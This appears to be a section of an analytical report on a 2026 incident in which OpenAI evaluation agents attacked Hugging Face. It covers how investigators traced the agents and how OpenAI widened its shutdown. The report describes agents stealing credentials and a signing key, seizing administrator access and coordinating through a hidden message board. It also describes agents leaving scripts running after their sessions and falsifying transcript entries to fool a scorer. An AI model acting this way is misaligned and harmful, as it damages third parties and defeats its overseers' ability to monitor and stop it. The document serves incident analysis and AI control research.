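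Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces the summary of Hugging Face's later technical timeline. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, dating from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the actions, about 44%, took place on 11 July.

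The evidence for these actions came from logs the agents had left on somebody else's machine. Before the intrusion, they had taken over a sandbox that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company, and they ran the campaign from there. Hugging Face retrieved some of the logs while fighting the intrusion and matched them with records from its own platform. Retrieving them was partly luck, because if the agents had wiped the machine, Hugging Face would have had to work mainly from what it could see on its own network.

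The log of actions is also much longer than a list of effects. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. A Hugging Face employee told the magazine that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result. Anyone planning a shutdown has to pick out the few actions that changed something. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes the company's warning that such agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret".

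Hugging Face could not tell who was behind the intrusion, and in its disclosure of 16 July it said that the model was still unknown. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, shows that the files the agents left behind would not have settled the question either. HiddenLayer found two public repositories on Hugging Face where agents had stored tools and stolen files, and retrieved 510 of the 544 objects in them. The uploads covered about eight and a half hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours.

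HiddenLayer found the same login procedure written at least three times, and signs of four duplicate programs running at once on one server. It described a highly capable actor with a poor memory, and suggested several possible explanations, including sandboxes that reset and multiple copies of a model working in parallel. The agents' transcripts later supported both explanations. There were hundreds of agents, but an operator who had only the files might have looked for a single forgetful one.

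### How the two investigations met

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Two days later, an alert about unusual use of accounts on the package store led OpenAI to investigate its own systems.

The agents had been storing files in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The account belonged to one of that company's users, whose password or key had leaked onto the internet. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July so that it could cancel them. Three things then matched:

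- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response.
- The hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package store appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- So did the same account at Organization 1.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies the first of these as the moment OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible. That match alone would have been weak evidence, because some of the Hugging Face credentials the agents used had been exposed on the internet, where two unrelated intruders could both have found them. The hostname and the outside account make a coincidence very unlikely.

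These identifiers were useful for tracing because the agents needed them to do their work and so left them in other people's records. None was designed for tracing, unlike the trace-id that cooperating services pass along. An operator tracing an uncooperative agent should probably look first for identifiers that the agent needs for its work.

Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, but nobody connected the two cases until a week later. In the meantime, agents attacked OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI reports that by 19 July they had full administrator access to one of its research clusters. If Hugging Face had been able to identify the source on 13 July, OpenAI could have stopped its agents before they gained that access.

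### What the message board showed

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. According to METR, they had two main sources. One was a copy of the part of the package store that agents had used as a message board. It held about 20 million entries, 1.2 million of which began with a prefix that agents used to mark their messages. Most of the marked entries were pieces of files. The investigators pieced together about 6,000 files and found about 63,000 other messages. The other source was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and tool calls, many of them millions of tokens long.

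From these, they estimated that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and roughly 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack, which Hugging Face and OpenAI had at first described as an attempt to steal the answers. An AI analyst classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It judged that about 60% mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR did not have time to check these labels closely. If the labels are right, they would have helped with the search, because agents interested in the scoring had good reason to return to OpenAI's systems once Hugging Face shut them out.

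#### Checking for missing transcripts

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators traced only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. The search had therefore found transcripts covering only about a quarter of the attack.

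OpenAI then searched for every transcript from those days that mentioned the board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators drew a new sample of 100 messages:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| found the agent, but not the action | 6 |
| found neither | 1 |

METR concludes that the agents in its set wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. With one failure in 100, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7%, as calculated earlier, so the sample barely supports "over 95%". The sample doesn't cover messages agents sent through other parts of the package store, or files they exchanged through outside services.

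Three of the six partly traced messages are especially relevant to shutdown because each appeared after its author's transcript had ended. A background script posted one about three and a half hours later. METR thinks the agent was probably still running and the end of its transcript was missing, but it can't rule out that the agent had finished and its script had kept running. Other agents deliberately left scripts running to wait for the scoring software to open a file and then report back to the board, by which time the agents would have stopped.

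#### Missing times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times, but no times for individual actions. To estimate those, the investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example after running a command that prints it, and spaced the other actions evenly between those moments. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each one from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, 90% of the errors were under about a minute, and the largest was about nine hours.

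That is accurate enough to show which day or hour an agent joined the attack. It is less reliable for a forward trace, which depends on the order of events. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. With errors of up to a minute, the estimated times might not show whether another agent acted before or after such an announcement. The test also used places where known times were close together, so errors elsewhere may be larger. METR found one falsified entry that seemed older than the board itself, and suspects its time or position was wrong.

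#### False entries

The falsified entries appeared in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. In some, the output was invented, and in others the command shown was not the one that ran. All the cases METR found were tests that were easy to spot. The agents' written reasoning showed that they wanted to deceive an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts, not the people who might investigate later.

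The 7% is probably an underestimate, since the search missed several cases that METR already knew about. Subtle falsification would also be harder to find than an openly labeled test. But agents had to take visible steps to set up the deception, and METR found no sign that anyone had erased earlier entries.

OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. But METR found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report unless the two are describing different logs. Either way, this is another reason to check an agent's transcript against records kept outside its sandbox.

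#### One coordinator

An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 set up the main board on the evening of 8 July. About ten hours later, it passed its notes to another agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent became a major coordinator and assigned work to other agents, which often passed parts of it on.

The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received assignments that came from this coordinator, directly or through others. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from about 15% to 49%. Even 15% would be a lot of agents for one to direct. But the coordinator was not one of the main organisers of the attack on Hugging Face, so stopping everything downstream of it would have been a poor way to find the attackers.

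#### Relying on AI analysts

Nobody could have read all this in six days, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. This used about $400,000 in computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators spot-checked the results but often had to accept them without verification. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

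GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR noticed that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had used stolen credentials and a misleading description to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. METR didn't catch it lying but couldn't rule that out. An investigator in this position should at least have a different company's model repeat the most important parts of the analysis.

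### How the shutdown scope grew

OpenAI didn't draw up one list and work through it. It stopped what it knew about, learned of more, and stopped that too:

| Date | What OpenAI stopped or removed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | nothing, although responders linked an alert to ExploitGym | the evaluation and the agents' administrator access |
| 5 and 6 July | the compromised package store and the agents' credentials | the models, which began new runs on 7 July |
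| 19 July | active ExploitGym runs, from 17:37 UTC | things the agents had created, and the board |
| 20 July | six pods, 311 repositories and 22 administrator accounts; all new ExploitGym runs | other work using the same family of research models |
| 23 July | all reported work using that family | work that OpenAI stopped two days later, and an unnoticed checkpoint |
| 25 July | all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it | the checkpoint |
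| 29 July | the checkpoint | nothing that OpenAI has reported |

A pod is a group of programs that a cluster runs as one unit. The repositories here are sections of the package store that agents had used for messages. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in its training.

#### The clean-up of 5 and 6 July

The July clean-up began because the agents' activity had overloaded the package store and made it unavailable. Responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories and scripts that could run commands. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, kept a copy of the store's storage and built a new store without the weakness they had found.

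This was a reasonable response to an intruder on a server, but it cleared the message board only as a side effect. An internal OpenAI team had seen an agent using the board in late May, but the leaders of the July response did not know about it or understand its importance. So they repaired what the agents had damaged and then let the same kind of agent back in, and on 8 July agents set up new boards.

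The models themselves may have carried over some influence from the earlier board. OpenAI had trained the main research model while agents had access to that board and the internet. Its later review found that serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common during one of the training runs. OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea of using the package store as a board more obvious to the agents. If so, the model's weights belonged on the list on 5 July, and work on the server could not have removed that influence.

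#### A key for a different model

On 13 July, agents stole a signing key from the package store. With it, they could create administrator credentials that the store would accept. They left the stolen material and code for using it in a part of the store that anyone with access could read.

On 19 July, agents from a different research model found it during a separate evaluation run. They used it to create a new administrator credential and regain control of the store. They did not need the earlier agents to be running or any program those agents had left behind. OpenAI points out that agents that could create new credentials at any time had no need to keep a program hidden on the server.

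This is the same problem as K and N in the running example, combined in one object: a credential that came with instructions. Stopping every agent that had been active on 13 July would not have prevented what happened, because the files would have remained. OpenAI had to replace the key as well as delete the copies, since nobody could be sure how many copies existed.

#### From alert to checkpoint

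The alert on 19 July came at 12:03, and OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents took over a machine in the cluster and created another administrator account. They also deleted some of the pods and storage volumes they had created, so a list of what existed at 17:37 would have left out things that had existed at 17:00. The next day, OpenAI removed the six pods that remained.

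At first, OpenAI listed things that the agents had made or used, but from 23 July it listed mostly models, apparently because someone realised that the next incident would not come from the pods. Even a company's own list of models can be incomplete. OpenAI found the last checkpoint six days after reporting that it had shut down all work with that family. It describes the checkpoint as low-traffic, which may be why nobody noticed it. An operator who searches only for busy systems could easily miss something similar.

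Some of what the agents set in motion was outside OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) reported that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident. They used one as a relay and another for storage, and only read from the other two. OpenAI could arrange to preserve and remove the files at Organization 1, but only Hugging Face could replace its own keys and rebuild its servers. Agents had left many programs running on those servers, and other agents could not control them either. One agent complained on the board that another group's programs were blocking its work and that the group had ignored requests to pause.

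OpenAI is now building tools that would let its staff halt evaluations by type of agent, type of work or task. It also plans to end an evaluation automatically if the people on call don't respond to an alert. Neither measure needs a trace, so both should be much faster than the response in July, but they would not have removed the stolen key from the package store.

No outside group has published a check of whether OpenAI's list was complete. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to help validate its main findings. METR and Redwood had a narrower assignment that covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their data came from 7 July onwards. OpenAI did not ask them to examine the earlier incidents in training, the attack on its own systems after 13 July, the full extent of the security breach, its safeguards, its planned repairs, or whether agents had used the board to attack anyone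 else. Their work is good evidence about how the agents behaved, but the information about the events of 19 July and every later step of the shutdown comes from OpenAI's own account.

### Testing the four relations

The incident is a real case on which to compare descent, authority, information flow and counterfactual dependence. The result depends partly on where the trace starts.

Tracing by descent would have found the six pods, the 22 administrator accounts and the programs that agents left on Hugging Face's servers, if somebody had complete records. But OpenAI's evaluation software started all 1,200 agents, so none was a descendant of another. A trace from PHASEONE10841, which set up the board, would have found its scripts but none of the other agents that joined the attack. It would also have missed the signing key, because the agents stole it rather than created it.

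Starting the trace from the evaluation fixes the first problem by including far too many agents. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands. If there were 20,000, only 6% of them were on the board. Including the extra agents hardly mattered here, since stopping a test run wastes only the time and computing power already spent on it. The same rule could be disastrous for a company whose agents were all doing useful work. A trace from one evaluation run would still have missed the different model that found the key in another run.

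Revoking authority worked well at Hugging Face. After the company cancelled its credentials and contacted Modal, the remaining agents reported that their keys no longer worked, and nobody had needed to know how many agents there were. But a chain of grants can't explain how the agents got their access, because they had found or stolen the credentials. A grant log would have pointed to the rightful owners. This approach failed more clearly with the board on 8 July, where there was nothing to revoke because agents could write to it without a credential.

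Revoking the shared credential that OpenAI gave its research agents could cause the opposite error, interrupting work that had nothing to do with the attack, because many research workloads used the credential to install software. A search of permission grants would also have missed the coordinator's assignments, because they gave the other agents work but no new permissions.

Tracing information flow comes closest to producing the list that OpenAI needed. It connects the agents through the board, and the thefts of 13 July to the different model on 19 July. It also gives a reason to examine the models that OpenAI trained while the first board existed. Before the attack took off, it would have identified attackers fairly accurately, since more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board went on to join in. Over the whole period it would have been much less accurate, because about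 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board did not take part. At least one of them read about the attack and decided that it should stay out of it.

It also has no natural stopping point. HiddenLayer downloaded files that the agents had put in public repositories, and Hugging Face had sent copies to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. Taken literally, the rule would put both companies' computers in the shutdown scope. An operator would leave them out because nothing there was going to run the files, but the trace alone doesn't show that.

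Counterfactual dependence gives odd results here because so many agents were doing the same thing. If PHASEONE10841 had never posted, the agents might well have gathered somewhere else, since another group had started a smaller board about five hours earlier. Two agents also seem to have invented private mailboxes independently, a few hours apart. As with interchangeable sources in a model's context, a test that removes one agent at a time could show that almost none of them made a difference. The test has to cover the whole group, or what its members had in common, such as the model and the impossible tasks.

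Something close to that test happened by accident. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that an AI analyst ranked as the most important coordinators of the Hugging Face attack. METR suspects that an outside process killed them. Activity fell sharply, but the attack continued. The remaining agents still had access to the credentials, tools and messages. That evening they got into Hugging Face's private network, and shortly after midnight they copied its source code.

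This is strong evidence against stopping only the agents that seem to be in charge, though it isn't a clean experiment. Many ordinary agents stopped along with the coordinators, and others may have given up because Hugging Face held nothing useful about the scoring.

A proper test would rerun the agents without the board, or without the messages from one coordinator. METR and Redwood could not do this because OpenAI had deactivated the main research model, encrypted it and closed it even to its own researchers. That was a sensible way to prevent further harm, but it also made it impossible to test what had caused what. A company that expects to need both containment and testing could keep one copy of the model in a sealed environment, with simulated versions of the services the agents used.
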